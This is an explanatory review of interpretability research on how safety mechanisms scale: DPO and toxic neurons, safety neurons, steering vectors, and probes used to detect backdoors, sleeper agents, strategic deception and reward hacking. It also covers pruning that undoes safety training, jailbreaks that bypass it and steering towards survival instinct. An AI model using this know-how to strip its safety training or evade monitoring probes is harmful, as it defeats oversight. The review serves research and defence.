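Lee and colleagues first released the study in January 2024 with results for GPT-2 medium only. The version they published that summer added Llama 2 7B, a base model. DPO again left the toxic vectors in place and made them less active, and the toxicity score fell from 0.359 to 0.138.

The route was different, however. The researchers did not find the shift from earlier layers that they had seen in GPT-2. Llama 2's neurons are gated, with a second set of input weights $w_i$:

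$$m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)\,(w_i \cdot x)$$

After DPO, both terms were smaller for the toxic neurons, so the model was in effect switching those neurons off at the gate.

Reversing the training also worked less well. Forcing the gates of eight toxic neurons open raised the score to 0.217, which undid about a third of DPO's effect, and tripling the other term raised it to 0.244, which undid about half. Changing seven neurons in GPT-2 had undone all of it. So the claim that the capability survives training carried over to a 7-billion-parameter model, but the explanation of how the model avoids using it had to change.

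### How much of the effect do toxic neurons explain?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues examined how much of DPO's effect depends on the toxic neurons. Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, is a co-author. They trained four base models with DPO on the same kind of data: GPT-2 medium, Google's Gemma 2 2B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

They measured each group of neurons with activation patching. They took the model as it was before DPO, set the neurons in the group to their average activations after DPO, and left everything else alone. If $T$ is the toxicity score, the group's share of the effect is

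$$\text{share} = \frac{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{patched}}}{T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{DPO}}}$$

In GPT-2 medium, for example, DPO reduced the score from 0.545 to 0.210, and patching the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe reduced it to 0.465. Their share is therefore 0.080 out of 0.335, or 24%. (These scores come from a different automatic rater, so they do not match those in the earlier study.)

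The table gives the shares for four groups of neurons. The first group contains only neurons that clearly promote toxic words. GPT-2 medium had 59 of these, and the other models had between 3 and 14 each. The last two columns are calculated from the scores that Yang and colleagues report.

| Model | Neurons that promote toxic words | 256 neurons closest to the probe | All active toxic neurons that DPO quieted | All neurons that DPO made less toxic |
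|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 20% | 24% | 41% | 121% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4% | 2.5% | 7% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6% | 16.5% | 2% | 117% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 3% | 3% | 85% |

The original explanation was already incomplete in GPT-2 medium. All the active toxic neurons that DPO quieted, about 4,000, together account for well under half of DPO's effect on toxicity. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier workshop paper, reached a similar conclusion, attributing 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity to the deactivation of toxic neurons.

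The explanation accounts for even less in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the column for all active toxic neurons covers about 61,000 neurons, which account for only 3% of the effect. This column doesn't depend on a fixed number of neurons, which matters because 256 neurons are a much smaller part of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752, than of GPT-2 medium. Larger models also seem to use more neurons at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged.

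Factors other than size also matter. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of MLP neurons, but the 256 closest to the probe account for 16.5% of the effect in Mistral and 3% in Llama. The shares also cannot be added together. In Mistral, patching about 71,000 neurons had less effect than patching 256. The two sets only partly overlap, and neurons interact, so each percentage is best read as the result of one particular intervention.

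### The replacement account

Yang and colleagues propose that DPO works through small changes to nearly all MLP neurons. For each neuron, they measured how much less it pushed the residual stream in the toxic direction after DPO:

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{dpo}} v_i^{\text{dpo}}\right) \cdot \frac{W}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $W$ is the toxicity probe. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron became less toxic. This was true of 52–58% of the neurons, depending on the model, while the rest became more toxic. The overall reduction is what remains after these opposing changes largely cancel.

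A neuron whose output vector points towards toxicity becomes less toxic when its activation falls, and one whose vector points away from toxicity becomes less toxic when its activation rises. Yang and colleagues split each case by whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO, which gives four groups.

| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Change in activation | Share of these neurons in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama 3.1 8B |
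|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| towards toxicity | negative | falls | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| away from toxicity | negative | rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

The original explanation covers only the group in the top row. The proportions differ between the models because 87% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative average activation, compared with about half in each of the larger models. Gating probably explains much of this difference, since the second term in a gated neuron can take either sign. All four models contain the same four groups, but the proportions in GPT-2 medium would have been a poor guide to those in the other models.

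Patching all four groups reproduces 85–121% of DPO's effect. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because much of it follows from how Yang and colleagues chose the neurons. They included every neuron that had become less toxic and left out every neuron that had become more toxic, so a large reduction was to be expected. Patching the neurons that had become more toxic raised the toxicity scores of all four models, as expected. These results show that the probe measures something relevant to toxic output. They are weaker evidence of why DPO changed the neurons as it did, and the size of a neuron's change had almost no correlation with how closely its output vector matched the probe.

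Yang and colleagues also tried a test that does not use any activations from the DPO-trained models. They took the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the probe, in either direction, and changed each activation by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. The toxicity score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as after DPO, and the other three models scored lower than they did after DPO. However, the change also reduced text quality. Llama 3.1 8B's score for how well its continuations of Wikipedia sentences match the real ones fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

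This is better evidence that tiny, widespread changes are enough to make a model less toxic. It doesn't show whether DPO relies on the same changes, because any method that pushes the model away from the toxic direction might have a similar effect.

The four groups also depend on treating toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues tried using three directions for GPT-2 medium, which roughly corresponded to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of output vectors then pointed towards toxicity in at least one direction and away from it in another. They could no longer sort the neurons into consistent groups, so they kept the single direction for the main analysis.

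The GPT-2 explanation holds only in part in larger models. In every model, DPO reduced toxicity while barely changing the weights. It also left the toxic output vectors in place, which supports the original conclusion that DPO does not remove the capability. The claim that DPO works mainly by reducing the activation of a few toxic neurons fails in the larger models and was only partly right in GPT-2 medium. Yang and colleagues draw a somewhat more worrying conclusion from their own account: if training masks a harmful capability with small changes spread throughout the network, small disruptions almost anywhere could expose it again.

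### From toxic text to refusals

None of the five models in these two studies was instruction-tuned. The researchers trained them to write less toxic continuations, a much narrower goal than following requests and refusing harmful ones. The evidence therefore comes from models that are about the right size but were trained differently from chat systems.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) studies a setting closer to ordinary safety training. It compares neuron activations during generation to find the neurons behind safe behaviour, then patches those activations to measure their effect. In several widely used models, patching about 5% of neurons was enough to restore most of the safety performance. That is far more neurons than the handful of toxic ones in the original GPT-2 explanation.

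Many of these neurons were also important for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the pattern produced by helpfulness training made the models less safe, and using the pattern from safety training made them less helpful. Adjusting such neurons to strengthen safety could therefore make a model less useful.

*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* uses a different detection method and finds safety neurons in a different location, mostly the attention layers. It looks for neurons that are consistently important when a model handles harmful requests. These make up less than 1% of the parameters and differ between languages. The toxicity studies examined only MLP neurons when they divided up DPO's effect, so they could not have found a mechanism in the attention layers.

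These results may be compatible. The smallest set of neurons that can restore a behaviour may be much smaller than the set that training changed. Refusing a harmful request may also work differently from avoiding a swear word, because it requires the model to recognise what the user wants. But because the results differ, a claim such as "safety depends on 5% of neurons" makes sense only if the behaviour and the measurement method are specified.

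### Does fine-tuning rebuild mechanisms or reuse them?

Findings from base models should be a good starting point for studying chat models if instruction tuning mostly reuses what the base model has learned, but researchers will have to start again if it builds new mechanisms.

The most direct evidence for reuse at 7 billion parameters comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash et al., 2024). Prakash and colleagues looked for the circuit behind entity tracking in Llama 7B and in fine-tuned versions of it, including ones for chat and arithmetic. Entity tracking is the ability to keep track of the things a text describes. A typical prompt is a list of which object is in which box, followed by a question about what one box contains.

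Essentially the same circuit performed the task in the base model and the fine-tuned ones. It tracks the position of the correct object in the list. When run with the fine-tuned weights, the circuit found in the base model performed better than the whole base model, mainly because it handled the position information better. In this case, both the broad algorithm and the components carried over from the base model to the fine-tuned ones.

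Entity tracking is a favourable case, however, because the base model could already do it, so fine-tuning had an existing mechanism to improve. Refusal is a harder test, since pretraining does little to make a base model treat harmful requests differently from other text. Fine-tuning can also move a circuit to other components, which is a problem for unlearning methods that target specific parts of a model.

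In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied safety training using an artificial language, which let them control exactly what a small model learned. Some combinations of a task and an object in this language count as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They compared three ways of making the model safe: training on examples of safe responses, DPO and unlearning. They also checked what they could on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

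In each case, safety training made a small change to the MLP weights that mainly affected unsafe inputs. The change moved these inputs towards directions that the layer's weights largely ignore, so the model processed them separately from safe ones. Jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) produced activations more like those of safe inputs, and the change had little effect on them.

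This agrees with the toxicity studies on the main point, that training left the old capability in place and added a small change that diverts certain inputs. Two results that Yang and colleagues cite also suggest that the change is shallow. Wei and colleagues (2024) undid safety training by pruning 3% of a model's parameters, selected for that purpose, and Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response.

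How widely training spreads changes through a model may depend on the training method. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on artificial tasks produced "wrappers", small changes concentrated in the later layers, whereas Lee and colleagues found changes throughout GPT-2 medium. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO discourages a large change in any one place because it pulls the model towards its starting version, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. They did not test this idea, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result for one training method applies to another.

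### Dictionaries and neurons before and after tuning

Another way to compare a base model with its chat version is to train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's activations and test whether it can also reconstruct the chat model's. If it can, the two models probably represent many things in the same way. Kissane and colleagues ran this test in their 2024 post *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. The autoencoders trained on base models worked well on the chat versions of Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model, but poorly on the chat version of the original Gemma 2B.

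A dictionary can do well on average and still miss the features that matter most for safety. Later in 2024, the same group tried to express refusal in a small Qwen chat model as a combination of a few dictionary features. For the same model, dictionaries trained on chat data gave a simpler and more interpretable combination than those trained on general text. This fits Goodfire's impression that features learned from real conversations were more useful for its chat application. The text used to train the dictionary may therefore matter as much as the model for a safety question.

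In November 2026, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap returned to individual neurons in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the version from before fine-tuning. They used models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of three ways:

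- *Backdoors* make a model behave badly only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that results from training on a narrow set of bad examples.
- *Subliminal learning* passes a trait from one model to another through training data that seems to have nothing to do with it.

Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. They also built auditing methods from the comparison, which search the weights for the trained behaviour, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Reuse helps because what a neuron did before fine-tuning is a clue to the new behaviour. The experiment does not settle how much instruction tuning reuses existing functions, because training a model to have one unusual behaviour changes it much less than turning a base model into a chat assistant.

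Yang and colleagues object that the original toxicity account treats each neuron as having a single meaning, which earlier research had called into question. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one example from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same neuron adds "John" when the answer is the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is the Gospel writer John. If this finding holds for toxic neurons, the main weakness of the GPT-2 account is the assumption that a few neurons could explain the whole effect of training, more than the practice of reading meaning into single neurons.

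On this evidence, some findings about a base model are more likely than others to hold after instruction tuning. If the base model already does something well, such as tracking objects, the mechanism it uses is a good first hypothesis for the chat version. The output vectors of neurons may also be fairly stable, since DPO hardly changed them in any of the models that Lee, Yang and their colleagues examined. Activations are less stable, as are explanations of which neurons make the model safe, so researchers have to check both again after tuning, preferably on chat prompts that include harmful requests.

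Yang and colleagues expect to find similar groups of neurons in instruction-tuned models, but they leave that test to future work. The test would need copies of a model from just before and just after DPO, because comparing a base model with a finished chat model would mix the effect of DPO with everything else the model learned in between. The Allen Institute for AI has published such copies for its Tülu 3 models, which it trained from Llama 3.1, so a researcher could repeat the patching experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions.

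## Do steering vectors and probes keep working as models grow?

Steering vectors and probes can be used without knowing how a model produces a behaviour, so they might work on larger models even where an explanation from GPT-2 no longer holds. Researchers have tried steering on chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. It usually has some effect, but the effect varies widely between inputs, and steering often disturbs other behaviour. Probes have transferred to larger models more successfully, and Google uses them in its Gemini models.

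### From GPT-2 XL to chat models

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced *activation addition*, which makes a steering vector from just two prompts. One has the desired property, such as "Love", and the other has its opposite, such as "Hate". The researcher runs the model on each, records the residual stream at layer $l$ and subtracts one from the other:

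$$h_A^l = h_+^l - h_-^l$$

When the model later reads a user's prompt, the researcher adds $c\,h_A^l$ to the residual stream at the same layer, where the coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the intervention. What the two prompts share should cancel out, leaving mainly the property on which they differ.

The early steering results came from GPT-2 XL, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, a vector for weddings made the model use wedding-related words in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues later used the method to reduce toxicity in larger models, with much smaller effects. The average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3 8B. OPT's text also became noticeably less fluent. The GPT-2 XL result was a poor guide to the safety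 benefit, but these figures do not show that steering weakens with size, because mentioning weddings and avoiding toxicity are very different goals.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, point out that activation addition did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their version averages over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise:

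$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal{D}} \left[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\right]$$

Each prompt $p$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is a multiple-choice question with two options. The completion $c_p$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and $c_n is the other letter. The activation $a_L$ is the residual stream at layer $L$, taken at the answer letter's token. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ at every token position after the user's prompt.

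The team tested this on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table gives results for six behaviours in the larger model. Each number is the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. For the last two columns, the model was also given a system prompt, a standing instruction to show the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
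|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Adding the vector increased every behaviour except sycophancy, which fell slightly. For most behaviours, the vector also had an effect beyond that of the system prompt. Each score comes from only 50 questions, so small differences mean little. In open-ended answers, steering generally changed the model's behaviour as intended, but large multipliers made the text worse.

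On this evidence, the steering technique transferred to instruction-tuned models. A vector made for GPT-2 XL has 1,600 entries and cannot be added to a residual stream of another width, so researchers use the same method to make new vectors. They also have to choose the layer and strength again for each model.

### How often does steering work?

Steering can raise a model's average score for a behaviour even if it has the wrong effect on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested for this using contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the logit of the answer showing the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this difference against the multiplier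 is the question's *steerability*. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model the wrong way, and in several datasets this happened on almost half the questions.

Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B. The researchers had already balanced the labels when they made the vectors, so balancing the data does not solve the problem.

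The two models largely agreed on which datasets were easy to steer (a rank correlation of 0.77). This suggests that the choice of behaviour matters more than the choice of model, which is encouraging for transfer. The vectors also usually kept working when the system prompt or the user's prompt changed, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the old and new prompts. This is a drawback for safety, because a developer usually wants to steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

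Studies disagree on how to predict whether a steering vector will work, so for now developers have to test each one on the model and behaviour in question. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that steering is more effective when the differences from individual pairs point in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer are well separated. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found the same two predictors. But *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours including personality traits and impersonations of public figures, found that measures of separation did not predict success. The results may differ because the studies tested different behaviours.

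The widest comparison of models covers other kinds of steering. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of their methods try to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as a list of countries and capitals, with a vector:

- A *function vector* is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. The researcher adds it to the residual stream when the model gets a question without examples.
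- A *task vector* is the residual stream itself at one layer, taken from a prompt with examples. It replaces the stream at that layer.

The team counted how often each method recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that a model reached with five examples. Function vectors reached that threshold in 20% of the combinations of model and task with the default settings, and in 52% after an extensive search for better settings. Task vectors reached it in 35%. All seven models with at least 13 billion parameters did reasonably well with task vectors, so size was not the obvious problem. Instruction tuning and other post-training improved the results for function vectors on average but worsened them for task vectors.

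The explanation that function vectors come from a small number of attention heads did not always transfer to other models. The original work found that about 10 heads were enough to build an effective vector in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model. In Mistral 7B, the vector for capital cities had little effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total.

Da Silva and colleagues also tested DoLa, a method meant to make answers more factual by comparing a model's predictions at early and late layers. It raised the original Llama 7B's accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 0.26 to 0.32. It made no difference to Llama 3 at 8 or 70 billion parameters and lowered the score of Qwen 2 72B from 0.44 to 0.39. DoLa is based on the assumption that right answers gradually become more probable than wrong ones over the layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of right and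 wrong answers rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing layers gave little information about which answer was right.

### Side effects and the comparison with prompting

A vector that produces the desired behaviour may still make the model worse overall. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger steering of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced more of the target behaviour, but beyond a certain point the model followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering towards one behaviour could increase a second, while steering towards the second reduced the first.

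Developers can also simply tell the model what to do. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) compares a range of steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on two models. Steering did not offer a better trade-off between effect and side effects than prompting on either model, but its strength could be adjusted, which made very strong effects possible. These results are less favourable to steering than those from Llama 2, perhaps because newer models follow instructions better, though the comparison did not test that explanation.

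If so, steering could lose ground to prompting as models improve. *HyperSteer* (2025) narrowed the gap with prompting by using a second network to generate steering vectors on request. But limited computing resources restricted the tests to the Gemma 2 2B architecture, and the paper acknowledges that larger models follow instructions better.

### Does the effect shrink with size?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, compared the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition and multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. For each model, they steered one layer at a time and recorded the largest change in how often it chose the expected answer. The effect was smaller in the larger models, and they summarised the trend with a curve:

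$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

Here $y$ is the peak effect and $x$ is the number of parameters. The paper gives no unit for $x$, but it must be billions, because the exponential term would be almost zero for all three models if $x$ were the raw parameter count. The curve then gives about 0.21 for 7 billion parameters, 0.09 for 13 billion and 0.08 for 70 billion, so almost all of the drop is between the two smaller models.

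The curve that Ali and colleagues fitted is best treated as a description of three measurements, not as a scaling law. It has three adjustable constants, and they fitted it to only three models. An equation of this form can pass exactly through any three points that fall and then level off, so a close fit is no evidence that the equation is right. A fourth model would have provided a test. The curve also fails for small models. For one the size of GPT-2 XL, it predicts a change in probability of about 1.4, but a probability cannot change by more than 1.

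The measurements could also reflect the strength of the steering vectors, since the study left tests of stronger vectors on the larger models for future work. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) varied the strength on Llama 3 Instruct at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The larger model needed a stronger vector to reach the same peak effect, and its text degraded less at high strengths. Other research has linked refusal to a single direction in chat models, including some with about 70 billion parameters, which also suggests that size alone does not make a model resistant to this kind of intervention.

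The two studies suggest that a larger model may respond less to steering at a standard strength, but they do not show that steering stops working. Both compare only a few models, and the model families differ between the studies.

### Models that correct themselves

A large model can also return to the topic while it is still being steered. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five instruction-tuned models to explain topics while steering them towards unrelated concepts. In one trial, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability and steered it towards body positions. The model began with standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to probability.

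Another model checked the answers for explicit restarts and scored each attempt for relevance. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered trials, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials.

The effect is real but small. In more than 96% of trials, Llama 3.3 70B did not openly correct itself. The rate of open self-correction also depends on the setup. In the main experiment, the researchers adjusted each vector's strength separately so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100. When they used the same strength for all vectors, the rate peaked at 1.0%. However, the measure excludes cases where a model returns to the topic without acknowledging the correction, so total resistance could be higher.

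It is also unclear whether size is the cause. Gemma 2 27B is about three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, yet both stayed below 1%. Only one model had 70 billion parameters, and the researchers steered it at an earlier layer, relative to its depth, than most of the others. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

The team then identified 26 features that behaved differently in on-topic and off-topic answers. Switching them off reduced the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, a relative fall of 25%. Successful corrections fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features caused no such drop, so the 26 features seem to matter, but most of the self-correction remained without them.

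The result also does not show that the model detects the steering. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy of the model the same off-topic text as the start of its own answer, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, so reading the text is enough to trigger a restart. Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Under continued steering, text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5 for relevance, compared with 30.4 for text that followed an ordinary on-topic passage of the same length. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of related experiments on whether models can detect concepts that researchers inject into their activations. He calls the results "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection.

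Developers should still take the effect into account, because a prompt can make it much larger. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the rate of successful corrections to 14.8%. This self-correction could help a model withstand an attack on its activations, but it could also weaken a vector meant to make the model safer. The experiments used deliberately irrelevant concepts, so they don't show how a model would respond to steering towards honesty or caution.

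### Probes on large models

Probes don't change the model's behaviour, so they avoid the side effects of steering. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on Claude models that the company had trained to have backdoors for an earlier study. They built a probe without any examples of the trigger, using the difference between a model's activations on "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated prompts that would set off the bad behaviour from those that would not, with a score above 0.99 (0.5 would be chance). But training the backdoors in deliberately may have made the signal unusually clear.

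Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using simple examples of honest and deceptive answers. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, including one in which the model hides insider trading. The AUROC scores, which measure how well a probe separates deceptive responses from honest ones, ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the main probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. The researchers still did not consider it a robust defence. At that false-alarm rate, a million ordinary responses would produce 10,000 mistaken flags to check.

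Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when an AI agent earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in its task, and presents probes that detect this in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be useful.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes Google's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs often failed on long ones. New designs, more varied training data and passing some cases to a second language model for checking all improved the results. Google has since put probes for misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is the best evidence that a technique from small-model interpretability can serve a safety purpose at the largest scale, although the engineers had to adapt it to real traffic.

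### Why a direction that detects need not control

A probe computes a score $w \cdot h$ from an activation vector $h$, and training chooses $w$ so that the score differs between, say, honest and deceptive answers. Suppose that, to a first approximation, later layers produce the behaviour in proportion to $r \cdot h$, where $r$ is some other direction. Steering with the probe adds $c\,w$ to the activations and changes the behaviour by

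$$r \cdot (h + c\,w) - r \cdot h = c\,(r \cdot w)$$

Training a probe does not ensure that $r \cdot w$ is large. For example, one direction might encode the presence of a trigger, while another starts the harmful response. If the two always occur together in the data, a probe can be perfectly accurate using only the first direction, but steering along that direction may have no effect.

Even a probe that detects the right direction may not align with it exactly, because its weights also adjust to cancel noise. When two classes of activations are normally distributed with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Contrastive activation addition uses the plain difference, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ helps with classification, but in steering it pushes the model along directions that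 may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model the colour of grass and found two similar features that responded to the idea of green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature mattered when they asked for the numerical code programmers use for green. Later parts of the model used the two features for different purposes.

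Some steering methods now handle detection and control separately. Zhi Wang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (2026), analyse an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters. The edit improved the model's mathematics by discouraging repetition. The researchers show that it amounts to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. They improved it further by training a separate vector to set that strength. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons work about as well as trained methods for steering, but usually less well than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text.

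In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from the same six questions that Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions, and no single steering intervention disabled the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them. Anthropic's probe had worked well in different models, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But they are a strong reason not to assume that a direction that detects a backdoor well can also be used to switch it off.

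A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model would not know the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers by learning steering vectors that produce the bad behaviour and then interpreting those vectors. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Knowing what a backdoor is for may not help either. In a summary of its work on poisoned models, another group reports that the direction associated with the attacker's goal did not help to find the backdoor.

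Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers. Much of the evidence on steering chat models, including the comparison of Llama 2 at three sizes, rests on multiple-choice answers, so it gives little indication of whether a steered model would still be useful in conversation. Other measures can also mislead. A LessWrong post on backdoor removal, which repeats earlier steering experiments on 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama chat models, criticises a metric that checks only for one exact output. If the backdoored model changes "I am sorry" to "We are sorry", the metric counts the backdoor as removed.

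## Did sparse autoencoders scale, and what is used on the largest models now?

Steering vectors and probes usually start from a property that a researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to list the concepts inside a model, including ones nobody had thought to look for. The technique scaled from a one-layer model in 2023 to GPT-4 a year later. Its benefits for safety have been much harder to show, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both invested heavily in SAEs, now put much of their effort into other methods.

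### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

SAEs are a response to *superposition*, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have entries. Suppose each concept $i$ has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 and is present with strength $a_i$. The activation vector is then

$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i$$

and a later layer can measure concept $j$ by taking the dot product with its direction:

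$$d_j \cdot x = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The second term is interference from the other concepts. It is zero if all the directions are at right angles, but GPT-2 small's 768-entry residual stream has room for only 768 such directions, and for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.036, positive or negative. If ten other concepts are present at strength 1, the interference is usually around 0.11, which barely affects a signal of 1. If a thousand are present, it is around 1.1, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once.

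An SAE uses this sparsity to look for the directions. Its encoder turns $x$ into a long list of coefficients $f(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. In the original design, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features. A larger value of the constant $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. The second term also makes strongly active features a little too weak, because shrinking them lowers the loss. Two later designs avoid this. TopK keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU removes coefficients below a learned threshold and leaves the others unchanged.

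### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published the first widely noticed sparse autoencoder results in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Human raters found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. Dictionaries for every layer of GPT-2 small followed in early 2024.

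In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reported a dictionary of 34 million features for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model answered as if it were the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and security flaws in computer code. A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a TopK dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

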